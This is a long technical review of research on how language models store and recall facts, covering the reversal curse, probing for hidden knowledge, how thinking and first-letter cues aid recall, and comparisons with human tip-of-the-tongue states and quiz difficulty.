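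GPT-5 recalls only 74% of its stored facts on the two reverse questions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found a much more severe form of this problem in GPT-4. The model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Cruise when asked who her son was. Across 1,573 pairs in which GPT-4 had named a celebrity's parent, it could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time.

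Exposure frequency might explain this, because far more text starts with Cruise and then mentions his mother than the reverse. To control the order, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote each fact in 30 ways but kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the name 96.7% of the time when given the description. When questions reversed the training order, its accuracy was close to zero. After training on sentences that began with the name, the model was given the description and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

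Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a recall failure, even though that last result looks like an encoding failure. The models they tested did worse on reverse questions only when they had to produce the answer. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues reason that a model that had never linked the two names in reverse should also have trouble recognising the answer.

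Models can also pass the multiple-choice test in another way. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on the same kind of invented facts, then asked them open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the models identified the right name from a description.

| Order in training | Produced the name | Chose the name from four options |
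|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the first row, models recognized the name but could not recall it, which is the pattern Calderon and colleagues describe. In the second row, models that could produce the name did little better than chance at picking it out. Lin and colleagues explain both results by the models' habit of starting from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, most of those facts began with a name. A model that works this way can take each name offered, recall its description and check whether it matches the question. This requires only the link from name to description, so the model's success doesn't show that it has also stored the link from description to name.

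Two papers from 2026 give reasons to think the reverse link is missing from the model. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models could answer in reverse only if their training had also made them predict the item that came first. The models' activations suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, training on one order leaves the weights needed for the other order at zero.

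Whether the reversal curse is a recall failure depends on what counts as storing a fact. A model that can name Pfeiffer when asked about Cruise has stored the fact that connects them, so when it misses the reverse question, it fails to use stored information. But it may never have stored a direct association from Pfeiffer to Cruise. Without one, it has to reach Cruise's name some other way and check it against the question.

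### Correct answers that never come up

Passages and answer options both give the model extra help. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead looked for stored answers in the model's activations. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. If the dataset's correct answer wasn't among them, they added it.

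They then ranked the answers to each question. Some methods used the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether an answer was correct. Another used a probe trained on other facts. Each question's score was the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one ranked higher. This is much like AUROC, but calculated separately for each question. On average, the probe scored 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best method based on output probabilities, with an advantage of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge.

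One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. In 1,000 attempts it sometimes answered "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. For these questions, asking the model repeatedly is practically useless for finding out what it has stored.

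However, a probe can rank the right answer first without detecting a stored fact. "Volvo Buses" shares a word with the question, which might have helped the probe. In the 9% of cases, the correct answer also came from a database while its rivals came from the model, so a difference in form might have helped too. Gekhman and colleagues reduced these risks by choosing facts that are hard to guess and keeping the test facts out of the probe's training. But the probe can rank the correct answer only after someone supplies it, so this is evidence of recognition. The same limit applies to the finding by Xia and colleagues that models recognise most of the words they consistently fail to produce, since a model can pass a four-option test by inferring which word fits the definition.

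### Why thinking helps

Thinking gives a model no passage to read and no list of options, so a model that answers correctly only after thinking must have drawn the answer from its own parameters and the question. Gemini-3-Pro recalls 83% of the rare facts it has stored with thinking, up from 63% without it. That is about as well as it does on popular facts without thinking. Thinking improves its recall of popular facts by only 11 percentage points. GPT-5 gains 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closes the gap between them.

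Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. It could make answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve the fact itself. They reject the first explanation for models trained to think, because those models also got the same question right more consistently across eight attempts, which wouldn't happen if their answers were only more varied. Greater variety may explain the results for most Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step. These models more often got a question right at least once but less often got it right nearly every time. Inference is harder to rule out, although each question asks for a single fact and doesn't need several steps.

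In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how thinking might help retrieval. They gave three models up to 100 attempts at each of 2,000 questions, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the share of questions that the models answered correctly at least once, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It helped no more on complex questions than on simple ones, which also suggests that the benefit comes mainly from recall.

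The first mechanism Gekhman and colleagues found, which they call a computational buffer, is that each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it has to answer, whatever the token is. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to the thinking mode can't account for the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler improved accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens, then reduced it.

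No amount of filler worked as well as real thinking. The second mechanism, factual priming, depends on the content of the thinking. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off, showed the model the remaining facts and asked again. The model did considerably better than with filler of the same length.

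For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. When thinking was on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off if it could see the list without the tenth king, but it named the seventh king when filler replaced the list. Priming is unusually easy here because the question asks for the next item in a sequence, whereas most facts have no such list leading up to them.

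The facts that a model writes down while thinking can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every one. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts and 26.4% of attempts with at least one invented fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both the invented facts and the wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with invented facts still did worse, but the gap was much smaller than across different questions. A line fitted to the results had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference. Most of the gap across questions therefore seems to come from their difficulty. They also did not insert false facts to test their effect, so an invented fact may sometimes result from weak recall on that attempt rather than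 cause the wrong answer.

Keeping only attempts with verified facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, by their estimate. This has limited practical use, because a checker that can search the web could look up the answer itself. The result is more useful as a sign that training models to recall accurate facts while thinking might improve accuracy.

### Training models to recall more

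In an August 2026 summary of their work, Calderon and colleagues suggest that future gains in accuracy may come less from larger models and more from better use of what models have already stored. Two teams have tried to train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Both teams rewarded correct answers to factual questions.

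Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning first. They removed any test question about a fact that was also in the training questions, so the models couldn't improve by learning the answers. Accuracy still rose by about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

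Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training to see which failures the training repaired. The trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time on questions where 9 to 16 of those answers were right, and 6 to 13% of the time where none were. The trained models found as many correct answers in one or two attempts as the original models found in 16 or 32, but with 256 attempts each, the difference nearly disappeared. Training had mostly raised the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce.

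The most useful training questions were those the model had got wrong in all 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the improvement from training on all of it. During training, the model made many attempts and occasionally produced the correct answer, and the reward then made that answer more common.

Reinforcement learning helped less clearly with rare facts. On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, it raised Llama's score from 23.5% to 31.4%, but ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reached 29.5%. With Qwen, the two methods scored almost the same. Fine-tuning can teach a model what sort of answer fits a question, so some of the gain on PopQA may come from better guessing. On SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4 or 5%, no method made a meaningful difference.

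Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model to use its thinking to recall facts. They first found that telling models to "think step-by-step" slightly improved their answers to factual questions but generally didn't help with mathematics, which suggested that developers had trained them to think well about mathematics but less well when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning on quiz questions then raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, from 60% to 70% on new questions of the same kind. The model also gained 4 points on Natural Questions, but its change on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not significant.

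The trained model's thinking was slightly longer but not visibly better. The right answer often just appeared sooner. This fits the finding that even filler text helps, since text doesn't have to look like good reasoning to help a model recall a fact.

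## Do models have anything like a tip-of-the-tongue state?

Thinking can help a model recall facts that it has stored but doesn't recall directly. But the model may write hundreds of extra words before it answers, which changes a lot at once. Psychologists use a smaller hint. They give a stuck person the first letter of the missing word and see whether they can recall the rest. In late 2026, two teams tried this with language models. Xia and colleagues used definitions of mostly rare words, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions.

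### Twenty-one failures, then a first letter

Xia and colleagues collected 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They removed proper names and any definition that gave away part of the answer, then had a model reword the rest so that none matched a dictionary entry the tested models might have memorised. In a pilot, models could name about 90% of the English words drawn from a collection of film and television subtitles, so the researchers filled two thirds of the final English set with words too rare to appear in that collection.

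Six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families took the test.

1. The model tries to name the defined word 21 times. In one attempt it takes the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, and in the other 20 it samples. The word counts as a failure only if none of the 21 answers is acceptable.
2. The model sees the definition with four options, in four different orders. Xia and colleagues count a failed word as recognised if the model picks it in at least three of the orders, and as unrecognised if it does so in one or none.
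3. They ask for the word again, with the hint that it begins with a certain letter (or, in Chinese, a certain character), and draw 20 samples.
4. For comparison, they draw 20 more samples without a hint, and another 20 with a wrong letter or character.

The six models each failed to name between 15% and 29% of the English words and between 57% and 72% of the Chinese ones, for a total of 5,178 failures. The table shows how many of these ended with the right word.

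| Second request | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

In one of these cases, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" instead of "unilateralism" until the prompt supplied the first letter. When the prompt supplied a wrong letter, the model didn't produce "unilateralism" in any of 20 samples.

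These percentages count a word as recovered if it appears at least once in 20 samples, so they are higher than ordinary accuracy would be. A word with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample would pass 64% of the time. The requests without a hint were scored the same way, so the letter's effect is better measured by the difference between the two conditions, about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. The extra attempts without a hint are needed because some words will fail 21 times by chance and then appear on a later try. If Xia and colleagues had compared the hint only with the original failures, they would have credited the letter with those words too.

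A letter might also help by showing which of several good answers the researchers have in mind. Three annotators checked the definitions of 640 of the English words that models had failed to name, and judged by majority vote that only 330 pointed to a single word. But this ambiguity doesn't explain the effect, because the letter added 50.5 points for the definitions they accepted and 50.1 for those they rejected.

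The gap between the languages is harder to interpret. Xia and colleagues took the Chinese words from a Taiwanese dictionary but estimated their frequency from mainland subtitles, so some words may be rarer in the models' training text than they seem.

### What the recognition test adds

Among the failures that Xia and colleagues could classify, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. People do much worse on a comparable test. In a 2016 experiment by Norman and colleagues, people who could not recall the answers to general-knowledge questions picked the right option out of four 33.7% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The two tests used different materials, though, and nobody has tested people on the same definitions.

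Xia and colleagues tested how often models pass by working out which option best fits the definition. They replaced the right answer with a decoy, a real word that fitted the definition less well. Models still chose the decoy for 28 to 41% of items. With the right answer restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy, so plausibility alone doesn't explain most of their success.

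Very rare words made the recognition test easier. Xia and colleagues tried 500 words such as "dittany", "tenesmus" and "muntjac", hoping to find more that models could neither produce nor recognise. Across four models, there were 635 cases where a model failed to produce the word but recognised it, and only 18 where it could do neither. The wrong options tended to come from unrelated subjects, so someone who has never heard of a muntjac could still pick it as the name of a deer if none of the other options was an animal.

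The ratio for four models fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese when the wrong options were closer in meaning and the model also had to define the word correctly. A stricter count, which treated a word as unrecognised if the model failed either check or the result was unclear, lowered the ratios to 1.7 in English and 0.65 in Chinese, so most of the Chinese failures then counted as unrecognised.

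The first letter is better evidence because the model has to produce the word itself. Given the first letter, the models also produced 49% of the English words they had not recognised, compared with 63% of those they had. In Chinese, the figures were 25% and 36%. Failing the four-option test therefore doesn't mean that a word is missing from the model.

### Does the letter unlock a memory or narrow a search?

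A crossword solver who is stuck on a clue often gets the answer after filling in its first letter. The letter may have revived a faint memory, or the solver may have tried words starting with that letter until one fitted. Xia and colleagues call these possibilities retrieval and constrained search, and concede that their controls cannot distinguish between them.

Giving a model the first letter of a word could make it much more likely to produce the word without strengthening any memory. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after reading the definition of "unilateralism", a model gives "isolationism" a probability of 98.8%, "unilateralism" 1%, and all other words beginning with "u" 0.2% between them. Twenty samples would all miss "unilateralism" 82% of the time. If the hint only rules out words that don't begin with "u", including "isolationism", the probability of "unilateralism" rises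 to 1/1.2, or 83%.

Most of the controls fit both explanations. A wrong letter would hurt a search because it excludes the right word. Xia and colleagues also gave four models in each language the first letter or character of a made-up word. The models produced the made-up word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they weren't simply inventing strings that started with the cue. But the prompt asked for a real word, and a search through real words would never produce a made-up one either.

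In another control, the models received the first letter of a decoy and produced the decoy for 14 to 21% of English items and 11 to 29% of Chinese ones. Under the same scoring rule, they produced the right answers to those items 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoys in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese. A search would also favour the right answers, because the decoys fitted the definitions less well.

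The most useful comparison is between right answers and decoys that fit equally well, because a search alone would favor neither. In English, the right answer came out 62% of the time and the decoy 33%. This is some evidence that the letter does more than narrow a search, but it rests on only 44 definitions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 percentage points. The right answer could also have an advantage that the matching didn't control for, such as being a more common word. In Chinese, the figures were 32% and 31%, which gives no sign that the letter does more than narrow a search.

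Narrowing a search by first letter should help most when few words share that letter. English words with the least common first letters were produced 65% of the time, compared with 56% for those with the most common. The difference is in the direction we would expect from a search, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

Prompting models to search explicitly for the word also works fairly well without giving them a letter. Xia and colleagues told the models to think step by step and list a few candidate words before answering. With five samples for each word, this recovered 31 points more of the English failures than asking again in the ordinary way, but only 6 points more of the Chinese failures.

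Either explanation would make a word available but not accessible, since a search can find only words that the model has stored. The explanations differ in which links they require. Retrieval needs a link from the definition to the word, while a search could use links from words to their meanings, much as models in the reversal experiments could pick a name from a list by checking the stored information about each one. A successful cue therefore shows that a model has stored the word and enough of its meaning to rank it above other words with the same initial, but not that the definition was already linked to the word.

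### The first token of a fact

Sok and colleagues gave models the first token of the correct answer rather than a hint about the answer. They placed this token at the start of the model's response and let the model continue by greedy decoding. For example, if the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and the first token is "P", the model has to continue from "P".

They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on English trivia and web-search questions. The cue reveals the answer when it is a single token, so their main results cover only answers of two or more tokens. The table shows four of the models.

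| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,628 of 12,253 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in every model, and at least 40% in all but the three least accurate. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the cue corrected stayed about the same. The cue also raised accuracy in each of the seven languages that Sok and colleagues tested.

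A token can be a much larger cue than a letter. In the English questions, the first token of the answer averages three to four characters, and "Leon" leaves little of "Leonardo" to recall. In Russian, the first token is often a single letter, which probably explains why Russian had one of the smallest gains even though models did fairly well on those questions without a cue.

Sok and colleagues also tried starting the models' answers with other text. A random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. The most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. With the 8B model, the phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. These results show that not every opening helps. They don't show that the models had stored the right answers, because an answer that starts with the wrong token will usually be wrong even if the model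 has stored the right one.

Better evidence comes from questions that models miss at first but can sometimes answer without a cue. Sok and colleagues had two Llama models answer each question 16 times with step-by-step reasoning. When at least one of those answers was right, the cue corrected about 60% of the errors. When none was, it corrected only 27% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 34% for the 70-billion one. Cues and repeated reasoning therefore tend to recover the same facts. However, one right answer in 16 can be a lucky guess, so the models may not have stored every fact they got right at least once.

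### Separating recognition from information

Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" from the letter "P". To control for such guesses, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. They ran each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer.

Suppose the answer to one question is Paris and the answer to the other is London. If the model uses the cue only as information about the answer, it should complete its answer to the Paris question about as confidently after "L" as after "P". If it has some memory of the answer, it should be more confident after "P". Each token is the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other, so a token that always leads to a confident ending, as "Leon" leads to "ardo", cannot produce an overall preference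 for the right cue.

They used only questions where the correct start of the answer wasn't among the model's own likely first tokens. They also compared starts that the model had given similar probabilities before it saw either one. A model is confident here if the rest of its answer has low entropy, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a few continuations.

The four models tested changed their original answers about as often after the wrong start as after the right one, which shows that they will follow a misleading cue. But they continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60 to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. If a model recognised the right start on some questions and had no preference on the rest, those figures would mean that it recognised the right start on about 20 to 33% of all questions.

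I think this is good evidence for some recognition, but it is far from enough to show that most of the corrected errors were recall failures. A model could also continue a start more confidently because it suits the question in a general way. For example, when asked about a Russian composer, it might continue a Russian surname more confidently than a French one. Matching the starting probabilities should remove much of that advantage, but perhaps not all.

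Recognising the right start to an answer when it is supplied is also easier than finding it. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete 36 answers to each question, each starting with a different letter or digit, then choose among them by their probabilities. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of questions, but choosing this way raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's own first character was wrong, its confidence in the continuation was higher for the right character than for a typical alternative 83% of the time, but higher than for its own choice only 40% of the time.

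This looks more like blocking than most human tip-of-the-tongue states do. A model's probabilities for the next token sum to one, so a high probability on a wrong answer leaves less for the right one. In the transmission-deficit theory, by contrast, a person can fail to retrieve a word even when no other word competes with it.

### Why did one cue recover so few facts?

Xia and colleagues also ran their test on 300 items that were not dictionary words: 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 products of two-digit numbers. Across four models, giving the correct first letter or digit recovered only 6 of 303 recognised failures (2.0%), and giving a wrong one recovered 4. With English words, the correct first letter had recovered 63% of recognised failures. Sok and colleagues corrected nearly half the factual errors of most models, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two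 experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Xia and colleagues | Sok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main items | Words that fit definitions | Answers to trivia and web-search questions |
| What counts as a failure | No acceptable answer in 21 attempts | One wrong answer |
| Cue | A hint about the first letter or character | The first token, already in the answer |
| What counts as recovery | One right answer in 20 samples | A right answer in a single attempt |

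The definition of failure must explain part of the difference. Many of the errors in the study by Sok and colleagues were near misses that another sample might have corrected. The cue corrected 66% of errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice. It still corrected 30% when that token had ranked below 1,000th, although sampling would almost never have produced it. However, a token that improbable may be unusually informative, because few plausible answers begin with it.

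The size of the cue can't account for much of the difference. Sok and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B only the first character of the answer and let it choose any token beginning with that character. Exact-match accuracy on ordinary factual questions rose from 50.0% to 60.5%, compared with 64.9% when the model received the whole first token. A single character therefore gave about 70% of the benefit of the whole token.

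When they forced the first letter to be its own token, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points, and the model answered "Gore Vidal" instead of "George Carlin". "George" is rarely split after the "G" in training, so a cue that looks smaller to a person can be less familiar to a model. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the letter in the prompt.

I suspect the items explain most of the conflict. The four models each failed on between 96 and 101 of the 300 items, even though they range from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and differed much more on rare words. The totals would be this similar if nearly all the failures came from the 90 multiplication problems, with a few from the capitals and elements. A model calculates a product, so giving it the first digit is unlikely to help it recall the answer.

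The prompt may also have caused some of the failures. Xia and colleagues kept the main test's wording, which asks for "a single English word", even though the answers were products of two numbers. Qwen2.5-72B recognised 100 of the 101 answers it had failed to produce, which suggests that it could do the multiplication but didn't give the results in the expected form.

Xia and colleagues interpret the 2% as a sign that their cue works on word forms and not on answers a model can calculate. That may be right for arithmetic, but it has little bearing on birthdays or bassists. Testing whether a letter helps with rare facts that a model persistently fails to recall would require running the 21 attempts and the matched retry on a set such as WikiProfile.

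### Is the name present in the activations?

No one has shown that language models retrieve words in two steps, as the two-step theory of speech proposes for people, and the models have no separate store for the sounds or spelling of whole words. A researcher can still check whether a model's activations carry information about the missing name after it reads a description.

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested three small models on 200 names of objects. AI agents wrote a description of each object without using its name. He compared the activations after each description with those after the object's own name and ten control names. At the best layer, the right name scored between 0.73 and 0.91, where 1 means it always ranked first and chance is about 0.27.

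To test whether these activations affected the model's output, he copied them into a prompt that lacked a useful description. Halfway through the network, copying the activations for the whole description made the right name 2 to 47 times as probable as copying those for a closely related object. But copying the activations for a whole description is almost the same as giving the model the description. When he copied only the activations at the last position, the name became at most 16% more probable than it did with unrelated descriptions, though the effect was much larger in later layers. Another method, which uses the model to describe a copied activation in words, gave results close to chance.

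He then looked at objects that a model failed to name but whose descriptions it could pick out from four options. For each one, he measured how closely the model's activations after the description matched those after a paraphrase. He then compared this match with the one for a similar object that the model had named correctly.

In Phi-3-mini, the activations for unnamed objects were no less consistent than those for named ones, within a preset margin. In SmolLM2-1.7B they were less consistent, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Qwen2-0.5B provided only 15 pairs, too few for a conclusion.

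Consistency between two descriptions mainly shows that a model has a stable representation of the object, which doesn't mean it has stored the name. The copying experiment tests that more directly. In all three models, the activations for unnamed objects raised the probability of the right name less than those for named objects did. The similarity scores did not differ significantly. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that some information about the name remains after a naming failure, but less than when naming succeeds. That could happen if the model had learned the name poorly or had trouble using what it had learned. He planned to test hints such as the first letter but didn't run that test.

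### The sense of knowing

People can tell without a test that a word is on the tip of their tongue. Cleary and Schwartz write that many hundreds of people have told them about such moments, involving the names of rock groups, words in a second language and products from childhood advertisements. *"Tip of the Fingers" Experiences by Deaf Signers* describes the same experience in deaf people who are sure they know a sign but can't retrieve it. They can often recall the sign's handshape, location and orientation, but have more trouble with its movement.

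Psychologists identify a tip-of-the-tongue state by a person's own report of it, then check it with a recognition test. Xia and colleagues couldn't assume that a model's reports about itself were accurate, so they used recognition and cues to classify the failures instead. Their "recognised failures" therefore include many cases that a psychologist would not call tip-of-the-tongue states.

When the missing word was "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism", and it gave the same answer again when Xia and colleagues let it say that the word was on the tip of its tongue. When they rejected that answer and asked once more, it replied that it didn't know the word. A person who kept answering "isolationism" would be wrong rather than in a tip-of-the-tongue state. Brown and McNeill's students had to realise that they were missing a word before they could raise their hands, and many then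 rejected similar words that came to mind. Across the models that Xia and colleagues tested, claims to have a word on the tip of the tongue didn't reliably predict which missing words a model could recognise.

These studies also don't show that models have the partial knowledge of a word's form that people often have. Xia and colleagues asked models for first letters, mainly to check their procedure, but the answers were hard to interpret. When asked in a new conversation, models gave the right first letter for only 34 to 46% of the words they could produce. One model that could produce "adventure" guessed "E", apparently because the definition had led it to "escapade". Models were always right when asked just after producing the word, but then they only had to copy a letter from their own answer.

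All three papers treat the human state as an analogy, and none claims that models share the experience. A model that doesn't report a near miss may still be able to detect one. Xia and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and they point out that the missing reports could come from a failure to monitor recall or from a style of answering learned in post-training.

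## Do people and models miss the same facts?

People and language models can both fail to produce a word they have stored, and both do worse on rare facts than on common ones. But they could still miss different facts, even if their error rates rise along a similar curve as exposure falls. For example, two students could each get 90% of the easy questions in an exam right and 60% of the hard ones without missing any of the same questions.

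### Two curves of the same shape

ACT-R's recall equation and the scaling law that Smith and colleagues fitted in 2026 are both logistic functions of the logarithm of exposure. The resemblance is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ACT-R: odds of recall ∝ n^(1/s)

Scaling law: quality / (1 − quality) ∝ S^0.20 × P^0.64

In ACT-R, n is the number of exposures, assuming the mix of their ages stays the same, and s is the noise in activation. In the scaling law, S is the number of works on a topic and P is the number of parameters. The exponent 0.20 is the fitted coefficient of 0.46 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. In both equations, the odds of success rise as a power of exposure.

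The powers are very different. If s is 0.5, ten times as many exposures multiply a person's odds of recall by 100, while ten times as many works on a topic multiply a model's odds by only 1.6. For a person's odds to rise that slowly, s would have to be 5, far above the usual range of 0.2 to 0.8. Some of this gap comes from the measurements, because ten times as many works on a topic may mean far less than ten times the exposure to any one fact. Averaging over facts of varying difficulty also flattens a curve.

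Even if the curves for people and models had the same exponent, their shared shape would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, a box could start with ten slips of paper that have wrong answers on them, and gain one slip with the right answer after each exposure to a fact. If a slip is drawn at random to answer a question about that fact, the chance of a correct answer is 9% after one exposure, 50% after ten and 91% after 100. This is exactly ACT-R's curve with s equal to 1, although the box has no activation, decay or neural network.

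The two theories also justify the logistic curve differently. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) explains that activation in ACT-R represents the log odds that a memory will be needed, and the logistic function converts log odds into a probability. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function because it keeps quality between 0 and 1, and describe it as "motivated by but not derived from" their account of interference. A straight line fit their data almost as well, explaining 48 to 57% of the variance compared with 50 to 61% for the logistic curve, depending on how they scored partly relevant references.

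### The same questions for people and models

In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on the same 3,968 questions. The questions came from a Japanese quiz app that reports the share of players who answered each one correctly. The researchers expected models to do better when the answer had a Wikipedia entry, because models learn so much from Wikipedia, but expected an entry to make little difference for people.

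| | Answer has its own article | Answer has no entry |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, first quarter of the question only | 47.0% | 26.3% |
| Swallow 70B | 91.7% | 70.7% |

GPT-4o's error rate is almost four times as high for answers without an entry, while people's hardly changes. People score low partly because they compete and can buzz in before the question ends. The third row is therefore the fairest comparison, since GPT-4o scores about as well as the players there. Its accuracy in that row is still 21 percentage points lower for answers without an entry. These answers also have more spelling variants, but the program that checked for variants made only 7 mistakes in 500 test cases, so marking errors probably explain little of the gap.

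The flat human scores don't show that people are unaffected by frequency. A missing Wikipedia entry is a crude sign of rarity, and the players who write the questions may give easier clues when the answer is obscure. The players' skill is also unknown.

Across individual questions, human and model error rates rose together overall. But in half of the settings that Sugiura and colleagues tried, models made the most errors on questions that only 20 to 40% of people missed. One of these questions asked for the portable lighting device whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". Two thirds of players correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch". GPT-4o almost certainly had the word "lantern" in its vocabulary, so the error seems to come from repeating a word in the question rather than from missing a rare fact.

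The agreement is clearer in a set of Dutch word puzzles from *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026). Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and the table groups the puzzles by how many of the speakers solved them.

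| Model | None of the three | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum thinking | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on puzzles that more people solved. Frequency probably accounts for some of this. The answer's frequency in Dutch news correlated 0.45 with the models' average accuracy and 0.34 with human success. If frequency were the only link, human and model success would correlate at only about 0.15 (0.45 × 0.34), but the GPT-4.1 figures in the table imply a correlation of at least 0.36. This rough calculation suggests that people and models share some difficulties that newspaper counts don't capture. The extra correlation may come from hard clues and from error in the counts, since newspapers are only part of what people read.

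These puzzles test searching as well as knowledge. Without thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46.5% of the puzzles that all three people failed to solve, and 72.5% with maximum thinking. People and models also fail differently. Of the 79 puzzles initially marked wrong for the best of the annotators who tried every puzzle, 47 had been left blank. Fietje 2 Instruct, a small Dutch model, left one of 188 blank, although its instructions asked for a word and didn't mention leaving a blank.

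Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, report a sharper disagreement. They gave 30 open models 8,640 French multiple-choice questions, then had five French speakers answer questions on the models' six best and six worst topics. The models outscored the people on their best topics but scored lower than the people on their worst. On those worst topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, whereas the models' scores stayed near 25%, the level expected from guessing, at every difficulty.

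Five people are too few to establish much, and Mosolova and Seddah call this part of their study a pilot. The topics were also picked because models fail on them, so some of the result was to be expected. And a model that is already guessing can't do worse on expert questions. Individual questions show the mismatch better. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, in India. Only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Blind guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers, so something about a wrong option must have led models to choose it.

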